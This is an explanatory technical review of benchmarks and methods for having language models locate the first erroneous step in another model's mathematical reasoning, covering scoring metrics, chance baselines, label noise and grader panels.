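# Can weaker models locate the first wrong step in a stronger model's reasoning?

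## What finding the first wrong step means and how it is scored

In first-error location, one language model, the solver, writes a step-by-step solution to a problem. A second model, the grader, identifies the earliest step that contains an error or marks the solution as error-free. Researchers use this task to measure how well AI systems can check reasoning they did not write.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematics solutions with expert labels, give a small example under the name math-22. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Its solution has five steps, numbered from 0:

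- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: So n = 28.

The right answer is 152. Steps 0 and 1 are fine. Step 2 correctly says that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but it uses the wrong formula for that symmetry. The formula also lacks a minus sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The right formula is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have turned 208° into 152° and finished the problem. The correct output for a grader is therefore 2.

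The grader generally receives a problem and a solution divided into steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁. It outputs the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. A step is usually a paragraph with one logical move.

### Why the first error and not all of them

Step 3 of math-22 is a true statement about cosine, and step 4 follows from it, but both are valid moves from a false premise, so calling them right or wrong can be defended. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because the correctness of everything after it is debatable in this way. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition proofs by leading 2025 models, counts any step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong. Whether steps 3 and 4 are wrong depends on the convention, but step 2 is wrong under either, which is a good reason to score only the first error.

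The idea goes back to work on training. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label solutions only up to the first incorrect step. They pointed out that without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. *FaithSieve* (2026) credits an earlier dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, with first making this search a separate test.

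Studies differ on what counts as an error. The *ProcessBench* annotators looked for miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justification. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics solutions, defines the first error more narrowly, as the earliest step that commits to a false claim. Under this definition, a plausible claim without a proof is not an error, and neither is trying an approach and dropping it. A grader that is strict about proof would therefore do well under the *ProcessBench* rule but raise false alarms under the narrower one.

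Omissions are hard to place under any rule, because a forgotten case has no step of its own. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to mark the last step when a proof leaves out a case. Their prompt for graders does not include this convention, so a grader could notice the gap, name a different step, and get no credit.

### Two kinds of grader, and what they are for

A process reward model is trained to score each step for correctness. Its answer is the first step that scores below a chosen threshold. A critic is a language model that writes out its examination of the solution before giving a verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave math-22 to QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger Alibaba model, it went through the solution paragraph by paragraph, tested the suspicious identity at an angle of 30°, got two values of opposite sign, and answered 2. The score depends only on that number, so a critic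 that named step 2 for a bad reason would get the same credit.

In that example, the grader was the bigger model. Safety researchers worry about the reverse, where a smaller model grades a bigger one. This is a problem in scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided.

An overseer in that position has good reason to want a location as well as a verdict. If told that step 17 of a forty-step proof is wrong, the overseer can check that step instead of reading all forty. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the difference this makes. In it, gpt-oss-120b judged whole solutions and, separately, single proposed errors. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random good item above a random bad one, was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. These are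 different sets of items, and some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss, so knowing where to look may not explain the whole gain. A location also helps with repair. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites evidence that models which fail to find a reasoning error can often correct it once told where it is.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The hope behind using weak graders is that checking takes less ability than solving. In the standard example, factorization, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate what it calls "verification asymmetry". *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the computational version to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick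 to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that the asymmetry depends on the task and can flip when a question has many right answers. For example, it is easy to write down two graphs that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of edges, but deciding whether two given graphs differ in structure can be much harder.

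Checking a chain of reasoning is also harder than checking a list of prime factors. One multiplication confirms the factors, but a proof needs at least one check per step, and a single check may require the insight that the problem was testing. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level training and only had to find errors, yet they hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, and Zheng and colleagues eventually gave them reference solutions. The advantage of checking over solving is clearest once somebody has named a specific error, because the checker then has only one thing to confirm. It is less clear when the checker has to find the error or establish that there is none.

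Pandit and colleagues offer more direct evidence for the optimistic view. They had three leading models grade their own proofs and compared, for each problem, the share of steps the model had written correctly with the share it later graded correctly. The second share was nearly always higher. This result is weaker than it looks, because a grader that called every step correct would agree with the human labels on exactly the correct steps, making the two shares equal. For the second share to be higher, a model only has to reject more bad steps than good ones.

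### The scores

Three rates describe a grader. They are easiest to keep apart by asking which solutions each one counts.

- The **acceptance rate** is the share of fully correct solutions that the grader declares free of error.
- The **catch rate** is the share of flawed solutions that the grader rejects, whether or not it names the right step.
- The **location rate** is the share of flawed solutions for which the grader names exactly the first wrong step.

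A grader that answers "step 3" on math-22 has caught the flaw but named the wrong step. The location rate can never exceed the catch rate, and it can be much lower. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught 78% of the flawed proofs but located the first error in only 28%.

Plain accuracy over all solutions is a poor summary, because it depends on the mix. The published *Hard2Verify* percentages fit a set of 42 correct and 158 flawed solutions, so a grader that passed everything would get 21% of cases right there and 50% on a set with equal halves. Researchers therefore combine the acceptance rate A with the location rate L in one of two ways:

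Balanced accuracy = (A + L) / 2

F1 = 2AL / (A + L)

The second, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it stays low if either rate is low. It differs from the usual F1 score in machine learning, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For tests that ask only for a verdict, the catch rate replaces L in both formulas, which can change the score substantially. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which accepted 56% of correct proofs, has an F1 of 65 with the catch rate and 37 with the location rate, both computed from the same step scores.

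Readers can calculate the two rates from the balanced accuracy and F1. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta prompted as a critic, Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 49.44 and an F1 of 2.50. The two rates therefore sum to 2 × 49.44 = 98.88, and their product is 2.50 × 98.88 / 2 = 123.6. They are the roots of x² − 98.88x + 123.6 = 0, which are about 97.6 and 1.3.

The algebra doesn't settle which rate is which, but the detailed results show that the model accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions (97.62%) and located the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed ones (1.27%). The location rate seems to be low because the model accepts nearly every proof, not because it rejects flawed proofs and points to the wrong place. In a separate run that asked for a label on every step, it rejected only 16% of the flawed proofs. This problem is visible in the F1 of 2.5 but not in the balanced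 accuracy of 49.

### What a guesser would score

Random guessing scores 50 only when the task is to judge whether a solution is correct. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the guessing baseline, reasoning that a guesser gets half of the correct solutions and half of the flawed ones right. But a guesser who has to locate the first error must also pick the right step, and so would score lower.

Suppose a grader ignores what it reads, accepts with probability q, and otherwise names one of the n steps at random. Its acceptance rate is q and its location rate is (1 − q)/n, so

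F1 = 2q(1 − q) / (nq + 1 − q).

With a fair coin, q = 1/2, this reduces to 1/(n + 1). The *Hard2Verify* solutions average 9.3 steps, which gives an F1 of 9.7, or 10 for solutions of exactly nine steps. A guesser can do slightly better by rejecting more often. The best choice is q = 1/(1 + √n), which gives an F1 of 2/(1 + √n)², or 12.5 for nine steps. The chance level is therefore near 10, far below 50.

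The table compares some blind strategies on nine-step solutions with three real graders from *Hard2Verify*. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns use the location rate.

| Grader | Acceptance | Catch | Location | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Coin flip, random step | 50 | 50 | 5.6 | 27.8 | 10 |
| Rejects three in four, random step | 25 | 75 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
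| Llama-3.3-70B (critic) | 97.6 | not reported for this prompt | 1.3 | 49.4 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 17.6 | 95.9 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 55.6 | 78.0 | 28.0 | 41.8 | 37.3 |

Measured against the right baseline, the Qwen process reward models' F1 of 37 is about three times what a guesser could get, though Pandit and colleagues describe them as performing far below random guessing at this task. Llama-3.3-70B is below chance. Skywork-PRM-7B is roughly at chance, because it rejects almost every proof, good or bad, and seldom at the right step. Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because a grader that accepts every proof scores 50, which is more than any other strategy that ignores the proof and slightly more than Llama-3.3-70B.

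Even 10 is only a first approximation, for two reasons. First, solutions differ in length, and short ones are easier to guess, so a random pick's expected accuracy is the average of 1/n over the solutions, which is higher than 1 divided by the average length. Second, errors are not spread evenly across steps. In *ProcessBench* they cluster in the early steps. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers the work of AI research agents, is an extreme case. Of its 116 runs with an error, 68.1% go wrong at step 0, partly because of how the test software starts a run. Always answering "step 0" would locate all of those errors, while picking a random step would locate only about 7% of the errors in the 116 runs. A judge that flipped a coin to decide whether a run had an error, and answered "step 0" whenever it decided there was one, would get an F1 of about 40.

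*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing graders with a baseline that requires only the published labels. The candidate baselines are three rules that ignore the content of the steps and always choose the first, middle or last one. Researchers pick the rule that scores best on a random half of the data, score it on the other half, and report how far the grader beats it. Few mathematics benchmarks report this margin, so small differences between weak graders deserve little trust.

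Exact matching also gives no credit for near misses, though chance explains most of the near misses on short solutions. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that when models named the wrong step, they were often close. On a dataset whose solutions have a median of five steps, 45% to 60% of the wrong guesses were one step off, but two different steps chosen at random from a five-step solution are adjacent 40% of the time. On PRM800K, a large set of human step labels where the median was twelve steps, about a quarter of the wrong guesses were one step off and nearly half were within two. For a twelve-step solution, chance would produce 17% and 32%, so the guesses on longer solutions were modestly closer than chance.

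Human labels have limits too. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two AI models. The two sources agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a wrong step, they chose the same one in 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% for random picks. This imperfect agreement suggests that some "wrong" locations are disagreements about where a muddled argument first becomes false.

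### The same words with opposite meanings

Papers in this field borrow the term "positive" from medical testing, where it means whatever the test is looking for, but they differ in what they count as a positive. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) counts a correct proof as the positive, so a "false negative" is a correct proof that the grader rejects, and a "false positive" is a flawed proof that it accepts. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the error as the positive, so a "false negative" is a first error that the grader passes over. Its "false positive" is a case where the solution does contain an error but the grader flags a step before it. The location rate in *LSR-Ben* is 100% minus its false negative and false positive rates.

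"True negative rate" has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues use it for the catch rate, while *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the location rate. A year earlier, the same research group had used it for a kind of catch rate in *Variation in Verification*, which counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. Rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is therefore a mistake by that paper's standard, but correct by the *ProcessBench* standard.

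## What the mathematics benchmarks measure and what they found

*ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* give graders the same task at different levels of difficulty. *ProcessBench* uses solutions by small and mid-sized open models, and the best grader of 2024 did about as well as a single human expert. *Hard2Verify* uses olympiad proofs by three leading models of 2025, and several graders with respectable *ProcessBench* scores failed almost completely on these proofs.

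### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took their problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems). Twelve models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The researchers picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

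Solvers break their text into paragraphs in very different ways, so the researchers removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between complete logical steps. In their example, this turned a solution about the foci of an ellipse from a series of very short paragraphs into four steps.

Three experts then labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth expert joined, until three had given the same answer. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total. These presumably included many of the hardest to judge, so the remaining set is easier for graders too.

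Annotators found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH. Some of these may be missing justifications, which the annotators counted as errors. Across the whole benchmark, 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions (23%) reached the right answer, so checking only final answers would miss them.

In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9 and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had 87.9. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 71.5. Knowing what a human would have scored helps show how much room for improvement 87.9 leaves.

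### How much room label noise leaves

The experts often disagreed about where an error was. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Another 25.6% needed a fourth annotator, and 26.6% needed a fifth.

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of one annotator's score. If the first three agreed, the first annotator certainly matched the final label. If the decision took four people, two of the first three matched it, and if it took five, two of the first four did. The first annotator's location rate on Omni-MATH is therefore

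47.8 + 25.6 × 2/3 + 26.6 × 1/2 ≈ 78.2%.

The same calculation for correct solutions gives an acceptance rate of 92.3%, and the two rates combine to give an F1 of about 85. The table shows the results for each subset. All figures except the F1 scores are percentages.

| Subset | Right answer but flawed reasoning | First three agree (flawed) | First three agree (correct) | F1 of one annotator (estimate) | F1 of GPT-4o | F1 of o1-mini |
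|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5 | 66.7 | 95.9 | 92 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 18.8 | 59.4 | 91.9 | 90 | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2 | 52.8 | 85.0 | 87 | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8 | 47.8 | 80.1 | 85 | 53.5 | 82.4 |
| Average | | | | 88 | 61.9 | 87.9 |

In 2024, o1-mini already agreed with the consensus about as often as one of the experts who produced it, even without the reference solutions the experts had. The estimate is biased in the annotators' favor, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the label and the most disputed cases were excluded.

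A grader could still score above 88, because a majority of experts is usually more reliable than any one of them, and a better grader could agree with it more often. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on the olympiad problems, so a grader that scores in the 90s may be losing points for correct answers. Huang and colleagues found such cases when they reviewed proofs that their datasets listed as correct but their graders had rejected. For the strongest graders, a large share of these proofs contained critical errors that the annotators had missed.

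Later work has mostly looked for harder material. Pandit and colleagues give 78.3, scored by the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, as the state of the art on *ProcessBench*, although o1-mini's earlier score is higher. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) left *ProcessBench* out of *Reasoning Jury*, their study of panels of graders. They considered GSM8K and MATH effectively saturated, and warned that graders may have seen even the harder problems in training, since all four of the benchmark's problem sets have been public for years. A grader that remembers a solution can compare it with the one being graded without checking the reasoning.

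### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code. Removing badly formatted responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Labelling took more than 500 hours and included three rounds of review, and the labellers had access to official solutions. The problem is open-ended for 78.5% of the solutions, so a grader can't rely on a remembered final answer to judge those.

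The annotators mark a step correct only if it is both true and sufficiently supported. In one solution to a problem from the IMO 2023 shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it.

GPT-5 had the highest first-error F1 (69.7), ahead of the open model gpt-oss-120B (60.6), o3 (57.3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.5), gpt-oss-20B (45.3) and Claude Sonnet 4 (39.3). Small gaps between these scores are weak evidence that one model is better, because only 42 of the solutions are correct and each one changes the acceptance rate by 2.4 points. Sampling error alone gives GPT-5's score a margin of about seven points either way.

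The drops from *ProcessBench* are far too large to be sampling error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. The cause is hard to isolate because the problems are harder and newer, the solvers are stronger, the solutions are longer and the marking is stricter. The comparison shows that a good *ProcessBench* score does not carry over to frontier proofs, but not how much of the loss comes from the stronger solvers.

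### Asking for the step or for a label on every step

A direct prompt asks a critic for the number of the first wrong step. A step-by-step prompt asks for a verdict on every step, and the researcher takes the first one marked wrong. Pandit and colleagues tried both on 23 critics and got mixed results. The step-by-step prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 by ten points but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's by twelve. They suggest that labelling every step makes a model examine the steps more closely, which helps if it is strong enough to judge them.

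The underlying rates point to a different explanation. The algebra used earlier for Llama-3.3-70B recovers them from the published scores:

| Grader | Acceptance, direct → step-by-step | Location, direct → step-by-step | F1, direct → step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 → 85.7 | 62.7 → 67.7 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6 → 88.1 | 49.4 → 51.3 | 60.6 → 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 → 81.0 | 52.5 → 51.3 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
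| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4 → 90.5 | 39.9 → 42.4 | 45.3 → 57.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0 → 97.6 | 25.9 → 24.1 | 39.3 → 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1 → 97.6 | 30.4 → 20.3 | 45.2 → 33.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 → 97.6 | 1.3 → 3.8 | 2.5 → 7.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro located no more errors with the step-by-step prompt than when asked directly for the first mistake. Its whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct proofs, as did most of gpt-oss-20B's. Across all 23 critics, acceptance of correct proofs rose for 19, while the rate of locating errors rose for ten, by at most six points, and fell for thirteen. The step-by-step prompt seems mainly to make critics more lenient, which helps those that raised many false alarms and hurts those that already accepted too many flawed proofs. The direct request may imply that there is a mistake to find.

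### Longer thinking, voting and pooling

A user with spare computing power can let one grader think for longer or run it several times and combine the verdicts. Pandit and colleagues compared these two approaches using a different score, called step F1 here. It is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps the grader passes and the share of wrong steps it flags, over all steps in the benchmark.

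Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the step F1 of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B barely improved its score. The researchers' explanation is that checking is sequential, so several low-effort runs can't replace a careful one.

But the voting rule may be at fault. Suppose each of three graders independently flags a given wrong step with probability r. A majority flags it with probability 3r² − 2r³, which is lower than r whenever r is below one half. At least one grader flags it with probability 1 − (1 − r)³, which is always higher than r. Graders that mostly fail by overlooking errors should therefore gain little or nothing from majority voting, and a lot from a rule that accepts a flag from any one of them.

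Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B three times on *Hard2Verify*, and each run flagged between 52% and 55% of the wrong steps. The formulas predict that a majority vote would catch about 56% of the wrong steps and that pooling the flags from all three runs would catch about 90%. The actual figures were 52% and 74%. Pooling fell short of the prediction because copies of one model tend to miss the same steps, but it still reached a step F1 of 80.2, compared with 67 to 69 for single runs and 67.4 for the majority vote. Pooling also combines the false alarms from every run, but these were few, since 81% of the pooled flags were right, compared with about 85% for a single run.

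Their own system, *Reasoning Jury*, adds a discussion among the graders. Each grader first lists the defects it finds, with step numbers. A moderator, which sees the conversation but neither the problem nor the solution, then has the graders argue until they agree or stop making progress. With three copies of gpt-oss-120B, the system scored 82.3, two points above simple pooling. A cheaper version, in which one model reads the solution and all the lists and writes a merged verdict, scored 80.3. Discussion beat pooling on four of six panels and lost on two, so most of the benefit comes from reading the solution several times. The panel with discussion cost $12.35 for the whole benchmark, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7.

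### Later models

Wang and colleagues also tested single models from early 2026, again measuring step F1. With the original *Hard2Verify* prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than GPT-5's 85.8 in 2025. With Wang and colleagues' own longer prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

Scores from different prompts are not comparable, even on identical data. The same gpt-oss-120B, at high effort both times, has a step F1 of 74.6 in the original study and 65.4 in the panel study. The longer prompt tells graders to leave out any criticism that isn't specific enough, which probably makes them omit some real errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 83.1 the year before is therefore not evidence that graders have got worse.

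The top scores are very close, at 85.8 for GPT-5, 85.3 for GPT-5.4 and 84.4 for a five-model panel that includes GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues call GPT-5.4 saturated on this benchmark. That could mean that the remaining errors are very hard to find or that the remaining disagreements are over debatable labels, and the scores alone don't show which.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.4 mini, which found about 90% of the wrong steps with both the plain *Hard2Verify* prompt and the paper's more elaborate method. The elaborate method did clearly better only on a harder set of longer texts. *Hard2Verify* may therefore be becoming too easy for its scores to distinguish the best graders, at least when those scores cover every step.

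### When later steps count as wrong

GPT-5 has a step F1 of 85.8 and a first-error F1 of 69.7 on the same proofs. Much of this gap arises because steps that rest on an earlier mistake also count as wrong. *Hard2Verify* has 780 wrong steps in 158 flawed solutions, nearly five per solution, so about 80% of the wrong steps come after the first error. A grader that flags the error two steps late still gets credit for every wrong step it marks from there on, but it gets the location of the first error wrong.

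Step scores depend heavily on this rule, unlike first-error scores. A grader that judges each step separately will accept a valid deduction from a false premise and lose points under the strict rule. Wang and colleagues therefore told their graders to flag every step that builds on an error.

First-error scores can also fall when step scores barely move. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview lost 2.9% of its step accuracy and 16.8% of its first-error accuracy on a harder set of tasks.

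### How long a step is

The first wrong step is easier to guess when a solution has fewer steps, but longer steps take more work to check. *Hard2Verify* solutions average 9.3 steps and Omni-MATH solutions in *ProcessBench* average 8.3, so a random guess does about equally well on both. Wang and colleagues report that *Hard2Verify* solutions average 2,008 tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with 755 for Omni-MATH solutions. A grader therefore has more than twice as much text to check per step in *Hard2Verify*, about 216 tokens compared with 91.

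Cutting the text into smaller steps locates an error more precisely but makes it easier to be off by one step. Most studies cut at blank lines. Wang and colleagues point out that this can split a block of code or a multi-line derivation, so they cut only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. An AI model can make more sensible cuts, but it may alter the text. This happened in under 0.5% of cases when Zheng and colleagues used one, and they removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

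### Natural and planted errors

Collecting real mistakes means paying experts to find them. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o to plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, which produced most of its 6,216 test cases. Because the errors were planted, annotators didn't have to vote on where they were. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so up to 8% may have faulty labels.

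The best models scored 68.8 on a combined measure of step accuracy, where random guessing scores 50 and human graders scored 83.8. Many process reward models were strongly biased towards marking steps as correct. ReasonEval-7B, for example, correctly judged 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. Process reward models also did better on later errors in a solution, while the proprietary critics did about equally well at every position.

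Finding planted errors seems to require a somewhat different ability. o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points on *ProcessBench* but by only 2 on *PRMBench* (68.8 to 66.8), where the errors are planted. The scales differ, and o1-mini was tested on only a 394-case sample of *PRMBench*, but the lead should not shrink this much if both benchmarks tested the same skill.

One likely reason is that Song and colleagues also plant redundant steps and circular arguments. A *ProcessBench* annotator would have had no reason to mark a redundant step that is true. Another is that the text after a planted error may contradict it, because on average only 2.1 of the 13.4 steps are wrong and much of the later text still comes from a correct solution. A solver that makes a real mistake usually continues in a way that is consistent with it. Pandit and colleagues say they use only natural errors because planted ones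 may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

Reusing old data also brings back the problem that models may already have seen it in training. Many process reward models were trained on PRM800K, the source of the *PRMBench* solutions, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all of them from its *PRMBench* comparison.

Song and colleagues also tested whether graders that do well on *PRMBench* are good at picking a solution with a correct final answer from eight candidates, a common way to evaluate process reward models. They found essentially no relationship: seven models with *PRMBench* scores from 47 to 65.5 picked correct answers 72.7% to 75.1% of the time. A grader can evidently be useful for choosing answers without being able to tell which steps are wrong.

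### Reasoning that backtracks

All of these benchmarks use finished solutions. Reasoning models also produce a long working text, or trace, in which they try ideas, recheck them and start again. A mistake in a trace may be corrected a few lines later, so the first false statement is often not the one that leads to a wrong answer.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built *DeltaBench* from 1,236 long reasoning traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning and average 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, each with its own sub-task, with an average of 16 sections per trace. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then marked whether each section was correct, whether it was useful, and whether it contained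 a reflection, where the solver re-examines its work. About 68% of the reflections did not lead to the right answer, so a reflection is weak evidence that the solver has fixed an error.

He and colleagues asked graders to find every wrong section rather than redefining the first error. They scored the answers with the usual machine-learning F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sections that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong sections that are flagged), averaged over traces. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at 40.8. Critics did worse as traces grew longer, while process reward models were steadier but scored lower. Calculation errors were the easiest to catch and strategy errors the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces.

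The strangest result is o1-mini's, which was 19.9 here after 87.9 on *ProcessBench*. The scoring may explain part of the gap. As Wang and colleagues note, the published scoring code counts a section as a target if annotators marked it either wrong or not useful, so a grader that lists only mistakes misses some targets. But this can't explain the whole gap, because o1-mini's flags were also right less often than GPT-4-turbo's.

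Scores have risen only modestly since. By the same measure, Wang and colleagues report 43.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 47.2 for GPT-5.4 and 47.9 for a panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120B. The scoring rule again matters more than the choice of grader. The *DeltaBench* rule ignores flags that come after the last annotated section. With all traces pooled, GPT-5.4 has an F1 of 46.2 under this rule and 26.9 if every flag counts. Because GPT-5.4 was prompted to flag everything that rests on an earlier mistake, many of the late flags are probably not false alarms in the ordinary sense.

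One trace shows why a new definition of the first error is hard to settle. The problem calls two sets of integers cousins if they have the same size, share no element, and can be paired off so that the numbers in each pair differ by exactly 1. It asks for the smallest possible size of a set with exactly 4,040 cousins. Nemotron-3-super, an open model from Nvidia, wrote 210 steps and ran out of room before giving an answer. The panel of Wang and colleagues flagged three of them:

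- Step 21 contains the claim that a set with consecutive numbers has no cousins. This is false, since {0, 1} has the cousin {−1, 2}, but step 22 corrects it.
- Step 49 contains a true claim with a gap in its proof.
- Step 205 belongs to an unfinished list of small examples. By then the solver had the right counting formula, but it never applied it to 4,040.

The first error is step 21 under the *ProcessBench* rule, even though that step did no harm. It is step 49 if errors that the solver retracts don't count. Yeadon and colleagues excuse both abandoned attempts and plausible claims without proof, so there may be no error under their rule, although the solver failed to answer the question. An overseer would probably benefit most from finding the earliest error that the solver never repairs and that the final answer depends on. A process reward model that scores each step from the preceding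 text alone cannot identify this error, because doing so requires reading to the end of the trace.

Backtracking also makes one labelling method less accurate. The method rates a step by how often new continuations from it reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that it overrates wrong steps when the solver later corrects the mistake.

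Repaired mistakes may be a small part of the problem in practice. Wang and colleagues ran a panel on 1,920 traces by Nemotron-3-super for problems from the 2026 AIME, an American high-school competition. Of the 3,384 defects the panel listed, 3.3% were errors that the solver corrected itself, and 27.4% were long stretches of reasoning from a false premise that it never corrected. Nobody checked these findings by hand, but the panel listed about five times as many defects per trace when the final answer was wrong as when it was right.

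These traces averaged 154 steps, so a step number alone may be too little to work with. Wang and colleagues had Nemotron-3-super retry the 877 traces in which the panel had found a real defect, 57.6% of which had ended in the right answer. On the retry, 71.2% of its answers were right when it received only the numbers of the flagged steps, and 76.2% were right when it also received the panel's explanations and severity ratings. There was no retry without feedback for comparison, so some of the improvement over 57.6% may come simply from having a second try. The five-point difference between the two kinds of feedback is firmer evidence that the added detail helped, though some explanations contained the correction itself.

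## How reward models and critics are built to find errors

On *Hard2Verify*, some graders accepted almost every proof, while others rejected almost every proof and placed the error at the wrong step. Much of this behavior stems from the source of the graders' training labels. Human step labels are the most reliable but also the most expensive, so most work since 2023 has looked for a cheaper substitute.

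### Human step labels

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and one solver based on GPT-4 generated all the solutions. Labellers marked a correct step positive if it made progress and neutral if it didn't, and they marked incorrect steps negative. They knew the final answer but had no reference solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step.

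Because labels were expensive, the team mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from its latest reward model. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the labellers, random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels as this method. As a result of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach a correct answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

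Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions to join the project. From this, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* infers that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. That is a loose upper limit, because many labellers may have done much better than the minimum, and the researchers kept testing them and removed those whose work got worse.

The reward model reads the problem and solution and, after each step, outputs a probability that the step is correct. It generates no text, so it needs only one pass over the solution, but it can't explain a score or use more computation on a difficult step.

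The grader's answer is the first step that scores below the threshold, so it depends on where researchers set the threshold. Suppose steps 0 to 4 of math-22, the cosine problem from earlier, score 0.98, 0.95, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 gives step 2, which is correct. A threshold of 0.35 gives step 4, and one of 0.97 gives step 1. Raising the threshold can only move the answer earlier or turn an acceptance into a rejection. It therefore never lowers the catch rate or raises the acceptance rate, but the location rate can rise or fall.

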